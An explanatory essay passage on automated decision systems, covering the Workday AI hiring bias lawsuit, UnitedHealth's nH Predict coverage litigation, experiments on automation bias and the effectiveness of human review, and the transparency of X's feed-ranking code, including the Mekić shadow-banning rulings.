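
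Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard Mobley had met a "low bar". Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, complains in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the judge gave more weight to Mobley's claims about what the products do than to Workday's evidence. This is largely true, but it is how the procedure works. A provisional ruling only lets other applicants hear about the case and join it, and the judge examines the evidence more strictly later. Workday's evidence at that point also consisted of little more than extracts from the plaintiffs' testimony, four written answers and one declaration.

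Later rulings have mostly widened the case. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants as well as employees bring claims of disproportionate disadvantage. HR Dive (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held the opposite, so a higher court could still disagree with her. In June she allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent wider classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex and disability as well as age.

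### Workday's reply

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. In one, Workday describes itself as a software vendor that "made none of the decisions". It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer chose whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. In the other, it argues that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined "there is no evidence" that its AI features ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

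The first argument is essentially the one SCHUFA made to OQ. Under Lin's earlier rulings, a vendor can take part in a decision that somebody else completes, so the argument does not defeat the claim by itself. Its strength depends on how recruiters used the labels. Workday's software had little part in what they did if recruiters at most employers never looked at the labels, but a large part if they worked down from "strong" and stopped when they had enough people to interview.

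Workday supports its second argument by pointing out that the plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. The declarations report the same outcomes from both groups, rejection or silence. This shows that people fail to get jobs even when the features are off, but it reveals little about whether the features reduce their chances, because most applications fail anyway. In 2024 employers made about 27 million offers from 356 million applications on the platform, or about one for every thirteen. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports these figures, which the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A useful comparison would need the success rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off.

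If each of Mobley's hundred applications had independently had that average chance of an offer, about 1 in 2,700 people who applied as many times would have received no offers. The real share is higher because applicants differ, as in the earlier example of ten employers. His record needs an explanation, but software is only one possibility.

### How applicants could know that software scored them

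Workday's second argument is hard for applicants to answer. To stay in the case, they have to show that its AI scored them and did not recommend them, but an employer's rejection email does not normally mention a score. OQ knew that SCHUFA had scored her and could ask for the number, whereas most of the people who joined the case against Workday can't tell whether they were scored.

Lin recognised the difficulty when she designed the procedure for joining. Under the District Court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), applicants needed to know only that they had been over forty when they applied through Workday's platform. They listed the employers they had applied to, and an independent administrator compared the names with a list of employers that had used the AI features. Applicants did not see that list. They did not see a general list of Workday's customers either, because the District Court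 accepted in its *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) that disclosing it might harm Workday. They therefore had to type in the employers' names from memory.

A match shows that the employer used an AI feature at some time, but not that the feature processed a particular application, since the employer may have switched it on later or ignored it for some vacancies. The plan left that question to a later stage, when the two sides would request records from the employers. The burden of proof stayed with the applicants.

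Much of the missing evidence is on Workday's computers, because it hosts the applications. It told the court in 2025 that it could look up the label Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant if its customers consented. Without their consent, its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it. Applicants' ages are also missing from the data the plaintiffs obtained, so, as Workday points out, their expert did not analyse age. Lin had expected graduation years to serve as a substitute.

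Still, Workday is right that an applicant was not harmed by an AI feature that never processed their application, and a claimant normally has to prove harm. The distinction matters because Workday's estimate that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period counts them whether or not an AI feature was involved. But applicants could not have known whether one was involved, while Workday or its customers hold the records, so very little can be inferred from the applicants' lack of evidence. A line in each rejection email stating whether software had scored the application would have answered most of the question.

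### Three hard cases

Suppose software ranks 200 applicants and shows them twenty to a page. A recruiter reads three pages, finds enough people to interview and stops. The recruiter never sees the applicant ranked 190th, who is on page ten, but nobody has rejected her. In practice the cutoff was number 60, though neither the vendor nor the employer set it. Under the CJEU's test the ranking would probably count as a decision, because the employer relied on it heavily and she lost any chance of the job as a result. Under Lin's definition, the software has ranked her and the employer has received the result, so the remaining question is whether ranking her 190th amounts to a refusal to recommend her. If the recruiter had read all ten pages, the same ranking would have been little more than a convenience, and only the employer's records can show how far anybody read.

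A default that staff may override is harder to classify. Suppose a benefits agency's software marks a claim for refusal, and the letter goes out after five days unless an official steps in. The banks that used SCHUFA's scores were also free to lend to people with low scores, but the CJEU focused on the fact that they almost never did. By the same reasoning, the agency's default would still be a decision rather than a recommendation if officials never used their power to override it.

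But a count of overrides can mislead. Suppose two offices each let 95 of 100 refusals stand. In one, officials study every claim before they look at the software's result, and they agree with it 95 times. In the other, they open only five files, overturn those refusals, and let the rest stand unread. Only the first office has judged all the claims. The CJEU was also concerned with a three-party chain in which the bank lacked information that the credit bureau held. An agency that runs its own software has that information, so the argument from the gap is weaker, and the agency can still argue that its officials' involvement takes the case outside Article 22.

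In the last case, the score is one of five inputs, and it can decide the outcome for some applicants but not others, even though it has the same weight for all of them. Suppose a lender gives up to 20 points for each of five items, one of them a credit score bought from another company, and lends to anyone who reaches 60. The lender will refuse an applicant with 30 points from the other four items and accept one with 65, whatever their credit scores. For anyone with between 40 and 59 points from those four items, the credit score decides the outcome.

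The two courts' tests may lead to different results here. The CJEU looked at what lenders generally do, and a lender that gives a score one fifth of the weight may not draw on it strongly, even though the score decides the outcome for some people. Under Lin's provisional ruling, the weight doesn't matter as long as the vendor's software played a part in the decision.

Counting the inputs to a decision can also hide the fact that one of them acts as a veto. The Wiesbaden court's finding was about scores that are too low, and does not imply that a high score is enough to get a loan. A bank may consider income, savings and employment before it lends to anyone, and still refuse almost everybody whose score is too low. The other inputs make no difference for the people it refuses on that ground.

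## Whether human reviewers really decide

The European and American rulings concern who legally counts as the decision-maker. In practice, much depends on how reviewers treat an output they are free to reject. Counting how often they override it is not enough to establish this, as the example of the two benefits offices showed.

### Authority, power and influence

Philosophers say that an instruction has authority when people follow it in place of their own judgement. Joseph Raz gave the best-known account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose two people who disagree about a debt go to an arbitrator, who weighs the reasons on both sides and rules. If they reargue the merits before doing what she says, there was no point in going to her. Raz calls her ruling pre-emptive because it replaces the reasons she has already weighed instead of adding another to them.

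People subject to influence or power still weigh a decision for themselves. If a loan officer considers a score of 440 alongside the applicant's savings and new job, the score influences her. If she would like to lend but her manager punishes exceptions, the manager has power over her. If she lets the score settle the matter and never considers the savings, she is treating it as an authority.

A reviewer who looks out for obvious mistakes may still be deferring to the system. Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones, using the example of adding up a long column of numbers. If exactly one of the numbers is a fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A very large mistake may show up only if somebody does the whole sum again. Similarly, a reviewer may catch a wrong date of birth but miss a badly wrong score.

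Deference is often sensible. Raz considers it justified when people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by judging for themselves. A doctor who accepts a laboratory's blood count usually meets that test. But staff can defer without this justification, and nobody needs to have granted the authority they defer to. On Raz's account, authority exists in fact where people generally comply and where they believe, or someone claims, that they ought to. Managers can make that claim for software, and staff can come to believe it even if the output is only guidance under the written policy.

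A patient whose insurer stops paying is subject to the insurer's power without having deferred to anything. The practical half of the second premise is therefore the claim that staff defer to the output and so give it power over the people whose cases they handle.

### nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is defending a lawsuit over whether human reviewers really make its coverage decisions. Many older patients go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Medicare pays if the patient needs such care every day and can, in practice, get it only there. Private Medicare Advantage plans must cover at least as much. UnitedHealth's plans use naviHealth, a company the group bought in 2020, to manage this care with software called nH Predict.

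According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), brought by the estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs, the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the software's estimates: length of stay, amount of therapy, likely recovery of function, risk of returning to hospital, help needed at home, and where similar patients went afterwards.

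The news outlet STAT made one prediction well known in an article that appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT*. The software estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her case is evidence about how an insurer can use the software, but not about UnitedHealth.

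Medicare asks whether a particular patient still needs daily skilled care, but an estimate of this kind predicts how long similar patients stay on average. It can be exactly right about that average even if many of them need longer, so even a very accurate model might be a poor basis for deciding what one patient needs. Its accuracy is also hard to check once insurers act on it, because if a patient leaves when payment stops, the prediction will look correct in the records.

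### UnitedHealth's account and the reported target

UnitedHealth says its staff do not defer to the software. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether the plan should pay, the case goes to a doctor, and only doctors refuse care. UnitedHealth Group says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict". About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 of these doctors.

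The same filing describes a less visible use of nH Predict, which is to help coordinators set the date of the next review. At that review, they either extend the stay or refer the case to a doctor. The company says coordinators use their clinical judgement to make the final choice of date. On this account, the prediction does not determine whether payment stops, but it helps determine when the question is considered. A patient whose next review is on day 25 is therefore unlikely to lose cover on day 17.

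STAT, by contrast, reported that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the software projected, and that employees had to keep almost exactly to the prediction "or face termination", according to its summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. An overall target presumably applies to an average, so a coordinator could let one patient stay five days longer only if other patients' stays were shorter by about five days in total. The plaintiffs repeat these allegations. UnitedHealth denies them in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), along with most of the complaint, including the paragraph about the database.

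If the reports are true, this may be what Raz calls power. A coordinator who believes a patient needs another week, but gives way to her employer because she fears for her job, has still made her own judgement rather than letting the prediction replace it. The patient loses the week either way, but the remedies differ. Training staff to question the software would not help this coordinator, who already questions it, but dropping the target might.

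### What the denial rates show

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained figures that insurers do not publish on prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before care begins. According to its majority staff's report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), in 2019 UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay. The rate rose to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all kinds of care hardly changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. For skilled nursing facilities the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests.

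The timing is suggestive, but these are refusals to admit patients, whereas the best-known complaint about nH Predict is that it cuts stays short. UnitedHealthcare told the inquiry that the software did not decide admissions. A company presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement", but UnitedHealthcare replied that the document was wrong if it implied a decision on admission. The company later said in a court filing that coordinators had not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorisation since May 2023, which suggests that they used it for some part before then.

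Refusals also rose at facilities for which, according to UnitedHealth, naviHealth does not use nH Predict. These include inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which offer more intensive therapy. In a letter to UnitedHealth, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited an inspector general's finding that the company had refused 66% of requests for admission to these facilities. An insurer can evidently refuse a great deal of care without this software. The 2024 report called the figures troubling whether they resulted from predictive technology or human discretion.

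The inquiry also found a direct sign that software can change what reviewers do. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Reviews became faster and refusals more frequent, although Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations staff noted that clinicians still made the refusals. In its minutes, the company attributed the increase to evidence against approval that the original reviews had missed. That may be correct, but the results would look the same if reviewers were deferring to the software, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which happened.

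### How often patients appeal and win

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Both figures are widely repeated, but their support is much weaker than this suggests. The 90% refers to the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the plaintiffs allege it "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but have not yet proved it. The 0.2% comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

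Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refused prior authorisation requests and at least partly won 80.7% of those appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. KFF's later *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, which uses figures that insurers published themselves, puts the success rate at 67%.

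In 2024, about 115 of every 1,000 refusals led to an appeal, and 93 of those appeals succeeded. The other 885 refusals stood without further review. If all 885 were correct, about 9% of refusals were wrong; if all 885 were mistaken, nearly 98% were. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because the doctor sends in better records. These figures cover every insurer and every kind of care, so they don't show how often refusals involving nH Predict were wrong.

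The high success rate of appeals counts against the claim that careful human review precedes every refusal. UnitedHealthcare's own staff discussed the problem at a meeting in January 2023. An email about the meeting noted "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in care after a hospital stay, and the group discussed using machine learning to flag the cases most likely to be appealed. The stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier, but staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that the company might focus on refusals likely to be challenged and leave other wrongful ones in place.

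### Where the lawsuit stands

Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The company accepts that he had the fractures and that it did not cover his later care, but denies that software made the decision.

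In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the suit proceed only on the claims based on the insurer's promise, in its contract with members, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators. The company did not have to disclose the source code. The judge has yet to rule on whether the company uses the software to decide coverage. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December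 2027. The 1% target, the disciplining of staff and the reliance on predictions to refuse care remain allegations.

### Medicare's own trial

In 2026 the government began its own pilot, which brought prior authorisation to traditional Medicare in some states, as Becker's notes in *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024*. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, covers six states. Private technology companies use AI to help review requests for treatments that the Medicare agency considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

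Under the terms the agency announced in 2025, only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. UnitedHealth says it already has this safeguard. The companies also earn a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to prefer clinicians who refuse. That incentive is limited because the agency can adjust the payments for quality and the trial excludes emergency care. A simple test of whether the clinicians really decide would be to give some of them the same requests without the software's recommendation and compare the results.

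### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Court cases rarely show what a reviewer would have done without the software, but an experimenter can vary the advice and keep everything else the same.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each worked through six written cases with a chatbot's suggestions available. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors whose suggestions were sound. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the errors lowered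 scores on those cases by about 23 points on average. The doctors did not copy everything they saw, but the errors still lowered their scores despite their training. No group worked without the chatbot, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

Discriminatory advice is harder for reviewers to catch, because each suggestion can look reasonable by itself. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose applicants for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not real recruiters and had nothing at stake, but even a careful reviewer could follow the software's suggestion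 when two candidates are equally good. The discrimination appears only when somebody adds up many choices, so a reviewer who sees one vacancy at a time may never be able to detect it.

Professionals did no better in a larger study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave hiring and lending decisions to 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair, and both groups were equally likely to follow it. Human oversight did not prevent the discrimination, and fair advice did not fully remove it because the participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews afterwards, staff said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to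 overrule the system.

People may defer to software largely because they defer to advice in general. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which the same advice came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants, including 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment, were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them wary, but the two earlier experiments gave the same result.

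### When people overrule good advice

Other experiments have found that people can rely too little on algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast, among other things, how well business students would do. Participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They forgave people's mistakes more readily than the model's.

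Experts can undervalue software too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, showed AI predictions to 180 radiologists and found that diagnoses did not become more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading of the scans. Judges also often depart from the risk scores they are shown.

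Staff sometimes overrule the software, but frequent overruling doesn't prove that they review its decisions well. Suppose software makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets ten wrong. A reviewer who reverses ten at random will on average correct one mistake and create nine, raising the total from ten to eighteen. Review reduces mistakes only if more than half of the reversals are right, so the reviewer needs some way of telling which decisions are wrong.

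There is evidence from real cases that human review can work. The call screeners who use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the child-welfare software described earlier, seem to have had a real say in the decision. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that the screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they knew things the displayed score did not reflect.

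### Ben Green's argument

Many laws assume that human oversight of algorithms works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green's first objection is that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do what these policies ask.

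The second objection is that an agency that could not otherwise defend a flawed algorithm can do so by pointing to the official who reviews each result. Requiring human review then makes the system easier to adopt without making it any better. When the review fails, the agency and the vendor can also blame the official, who had the last word. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

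Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before using it. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The experiments on discriminatory advice support the first objection. Allegheny is a counterexample, but Green's proposal allows for it by asking for evidence case by case. The second objection only partly fits UnitedHealth. The company defends itself by pointing to its doctors, but the plaintiffs' surviving claims rest on the promise that doctors would decide, so requiring a human can create a duty that courts can enforce. Green's worry applies more strongly where a human's presence alone makes a decision lawful, whatever that person does.

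### What real review would require

A reviewer needs enough time to read each claim. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that a system at the insurer Cigna let its doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors cannot have read the files, so the quality of their judgement made no difference.

Reviewers need information as much as time. The Allegheny screeners could catch wrong scores because they knew something the score left out, whereas an official who sees only the software's summary can do little but agree. Having reviewers record their own view before they see the output would probably also help, but it takes longer and reduces the savings that led the operator to buy the software.

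Reviewers also need the power to change the result. UnitedHealth says its coordinators can extend a stay on their own authority but cannot end one. This protects patients as long as the coordinators are really free to extend stays. In cases involving Uber and Ola drivers, Dutch courts have had to consider whether staff had any real part in decisions that software had prepared.

Finally, reviewers must be able to disagree without being penalized. The alleged 1% target would fail this condition, but an employer can also discourage disagreement in milder ways. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations staff read an email from a manager at the insurer CVS, responding to a plan to send doctors fewer "unnecessary" cases, as suggesting that the plan's success could be measured by how often the doctors denied cases. Under such a measure, a doctor who approves a case makes the referral look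 like a mistake.

These conditions are necessary but may not be enough. The doctors in Pakistan had training, the power to reject every suggestion and no reason to fear doing so, yet wrong suggestions still lowered their scores. An operator could test its reviewers as the experimenters did, by slipping outputs it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work. If the reviewers approve most of them, the software is making the decisions. The operator would need a check to stop the wrong outputs before they reach anybody.

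## What is hidden, and from whom: the ranking of social media feeds

The third premise is that affected people cannot see what these systems do. OQ could not see how SCHUFA calculated her score, and most of the Workday applicants cannot tell whether software scored them. The premise is easier to test for one kind of concealment at a time.

### Four things an operator can hide

An operator can hide that a system exists, that it was used on a particular person, how it works, and what difference it made to that person. The last of these is often the hardest to find out, because it means comparing the outcome with one that never happened. A loan applicant who has the lender's scorecard can make that comparison by hand, but a social media user never sees the feed she would have had under another ranking.

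Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), traces opacity to three sources. Companies and governments keep some systems secret on purpose, sometimes as trade secrets. Most people cannot read code, so they learn little from it even when it is public. Models learned from data on a large scale can be too complex for even the engineers who built them to follow. Each source calls for a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, and experts or journalists can explain code to people who cannot read it. Neither makes a complex model simple, although people with access to one can still change its inputs and observe the results.

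Social media feeds show all three. X, formerly Twitter, is the best case to study because it is the only major network to have published parts of its ranking code, and it has done so several times.

### From candidate posts to a score

X (2026) describes the steps in notes that accompany the code. When a user opens the "For You" feed, software first collects candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a model picks others from the rest of the network because they resemble posts the user has reacted to before. The software then removes duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked. For each remaining post, a second model predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. It also predicts unwelcome reactions, such as blocking the author or reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up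 the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

In the code that the company published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Suppose that only likes and replies count, and that the model has made these predictions about two posts for one user:

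| | Chance of a like | Points | Chance of a reply | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.050 | 1% | 0.135 | **0.185** |
| Post B | 4% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.405 | **0.425** |

The user sees post B first, although she is two and a half times as likely to like post A. The order depends on the weight given to a reply. At 1.5 the two posts would tie, and below that post A would come first. Someone at the company chose 13.5. The weight was much higher in an earlier version of the table, when a reply was worth 27 reposts, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The formula also does not distinguish friendly replies from furious ones.

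### What X has published since

In January 2026 X released the code of a new ranking system. According to the release's notes, engineers had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and handed the predictions to a model based on Grok, the language model from X's sister company xAI. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that this time X withheld the weights "for security reasons". PPC Land reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised a new release every four weeks. The next major releases came in May, with a small trained model that outsiders could run, and in August, with the weights and the rules that limit a post's visibility.

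*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer examined the August code with AI help, counts about sixty predictions for each post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, while a reply now has 5, copying the link 20, and a report minus 234. Each second the user is likely to spend looking at the post adds 0.004. The Knight First Amendment Institute had praised the 2023 formula for apparently ignoring that kind of signal, since people linger over trashy posts they would never choose to share.

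With the August weights, post A scores 0.10 and post B 0.17, so B still comes first. But a reply counts 20 instead of 5 if the user and the author of an original post follow each other. If this applies only to post A, its score rises to 0.25 and it overtakes B. A predicted chance of one in a thousand that this user will report post B has an even larger effect, lowering B's score by 0.234 and placing it below every post with a positive score.

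After summing a post's score, the software reduces it to 75% if the user does not follow the author, and to 62.5% if it is the second post by the same author. It then selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows about 35 of them. A separate set of rules decides whether a post may appear at all, and it includes 26 extra checks for authors the user does not follow, so a post can reach an author's followers but be hidden from everyone else.

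Users misunderstood the formula even after its numbers were fully disclosed. They divided 234 by 0.5 and told one another that a single report cancels 468 likes. But the formula multiplies these numbers by the predicted behaviour of one viewer, not by counts of likes or reports. Burrell attributes this kind of opacity to a lack of technical knowledge.

### What the code leaves out

X is open about ranking posts, and since August programmers have been able to learn a good deal about how it does so. But X has not published the trained model that makes the predictions for its real feed. This is like the lender in the earlier example publishing its points table but filling in every applicant's answers itself, in private. Outsiders know that a reply counts for 5, but they cannot find out why the model gave post B a 3% chance of getting one. The company made the same choice in 2023, and *Twitter's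 Recommendation Algorithm* quotes its statement that it was withholding the training data and the model's internal parameters.

X also blanked out some of the cut-offs in its safety rules. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published, as a commenter on Slashdot (2026) pointed out. Even an accurate release goes out of date when X changes its algorithm, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported another change in October.

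Secrecy is only part of the reason feed ranking is hard to inspect. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that decisions were moving into neural networks that even X's engineers do not fully understand. An expert quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk no longer has to tell programmers to favour his politics, because a model that has learned that anger holds attention will produce that result without such an instruction. This claim cannot be confirmed or refuted from the published code, so the absence of a political rule there is poor evidence that the feed has no political slant.

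### The restriction of Danny Mekić's account

Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student with a paid subscription to X, could not see that X's system had restricted his account. In 2023 he wrote an article in the newspaper de Volkskrant about a proposed European law against child abuse, which he thought would allow mass surveillance, and posted about it on X. Soon afterwards other users told him they couldn't find his account, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025). This is usually called shadow banning. The user can still post and read as before, but other people see the posts less often or not at all.

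X had recently been planning to tell users about such restrictions. Fortune (2023) reported that in late September 2023 one of its designers showed mock-ups of an alert saying that X had added a label to the user's account "which may impact its reach". Mekić learned of his restriction from his readers, received no explanation from X, and went to court. The Amsterdam district court received his petition under data protection law on 20 November (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). In a letter dated 12 January 2024, X said it had temporarily restricted his whole account because of one post from 11 October. It had since reviewed the post and found that it broke no rule, so by X's own assessment the restriction was a false positive.

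In July 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled for Mekić in two cases, one under the GDPR and one under the EU's Digital Services Act. In the second, according to *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024), it found that X had broken the Act by silently hiding his account from search suggestions and failing to give users a single point of contact. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, describes it as the first ruling on shadow banning under the Act, as far as he knows, and the first award of damages. Mekić had claimed $1.87, but X had objected to the small claims procedure partly because the outcome might affect other cases and cost it far more.

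X continued to resist, and the court later upheld penalty payments against it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. Mekić told Universiteit Leiden (2025) that platforms prefer that users cannot check for restrictions, because users who can may complain or sue.

X has since disclosed more. In August 2026 it began testing a tool that lets users download the labels it has put on their posts over the past month. Social Media Today reports that the test was open to a random group of accounts at least a year old, and that the results took some work to understand. In September X started telling users when local law had reduced a post's visibility (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*).

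### What the Digital Services Act requires

Mekić won under Article 17, which applies when a platform restricts content or an account because it considers the content illegal or against its rules. Making a post less visible counts as a restriction. The platform must give the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on, the law or rule it applied, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision.

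Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their ranking systems, in plain language, in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, explain why some count more than others, and describe any options users have to change the parameters. Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each ranked feed that does not depend on profiling the user. In October 2025 the campaign group Bits of Freedom won a case against Meta over how easily users could choose such a feed and keep it. Baneke, Mandrescu and Wolters (2025) call it the first successful collective claim under the Act in the Netherlands.

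These duties do not require a platform to give an author reasons when its formula simply gives a post a low score. If X had never restricted Mekić, but its model had predicted that few people would reply to him, he would have lost readers in much the same way, with no right to an explanation and no way to tell the two situations apart. The distinction is still hard to avoid, because a feed that shows about 35 posts out of several thousand leaves most of them out, and no platform could send an explanation each time. It would be more realistic to demand a monthly summary of how often the system showed an author's posts, and to whom.

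The European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act in December 2025, though for other transparency failures. It has also ordered X to keep records about its algorithms until the end of 2026, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's X to open source new algorithm in seven days*.

### Experiments on what ranking does to people

Users cannot tell from experience what effect a ranking has had on their opinions, but researchers can estimate the average effect on a group by giving randomly chosen people a different feed. The largest early attempt took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, and its results were published in 2023. Academics working with Meta recruited more than 20,000 users on each platform and moved some of them to a chronological feed for three months. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026)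 that those users became less active and saw substantially different political content, but that the academics detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment that kept the ranked feed but changed users' exposure to one kind of post. The researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could reorder the feed as it loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight traits, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

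After three days without changes, the extension pushed the flagged posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another, while control groups saw their normal feeds. A week later, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. The estimates are imprecise, and the warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4 degrees. Because the final survey came the day after the experiment, nobody knows how long the effect lasted. About 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a ranking can change people's feelings without their noticing.

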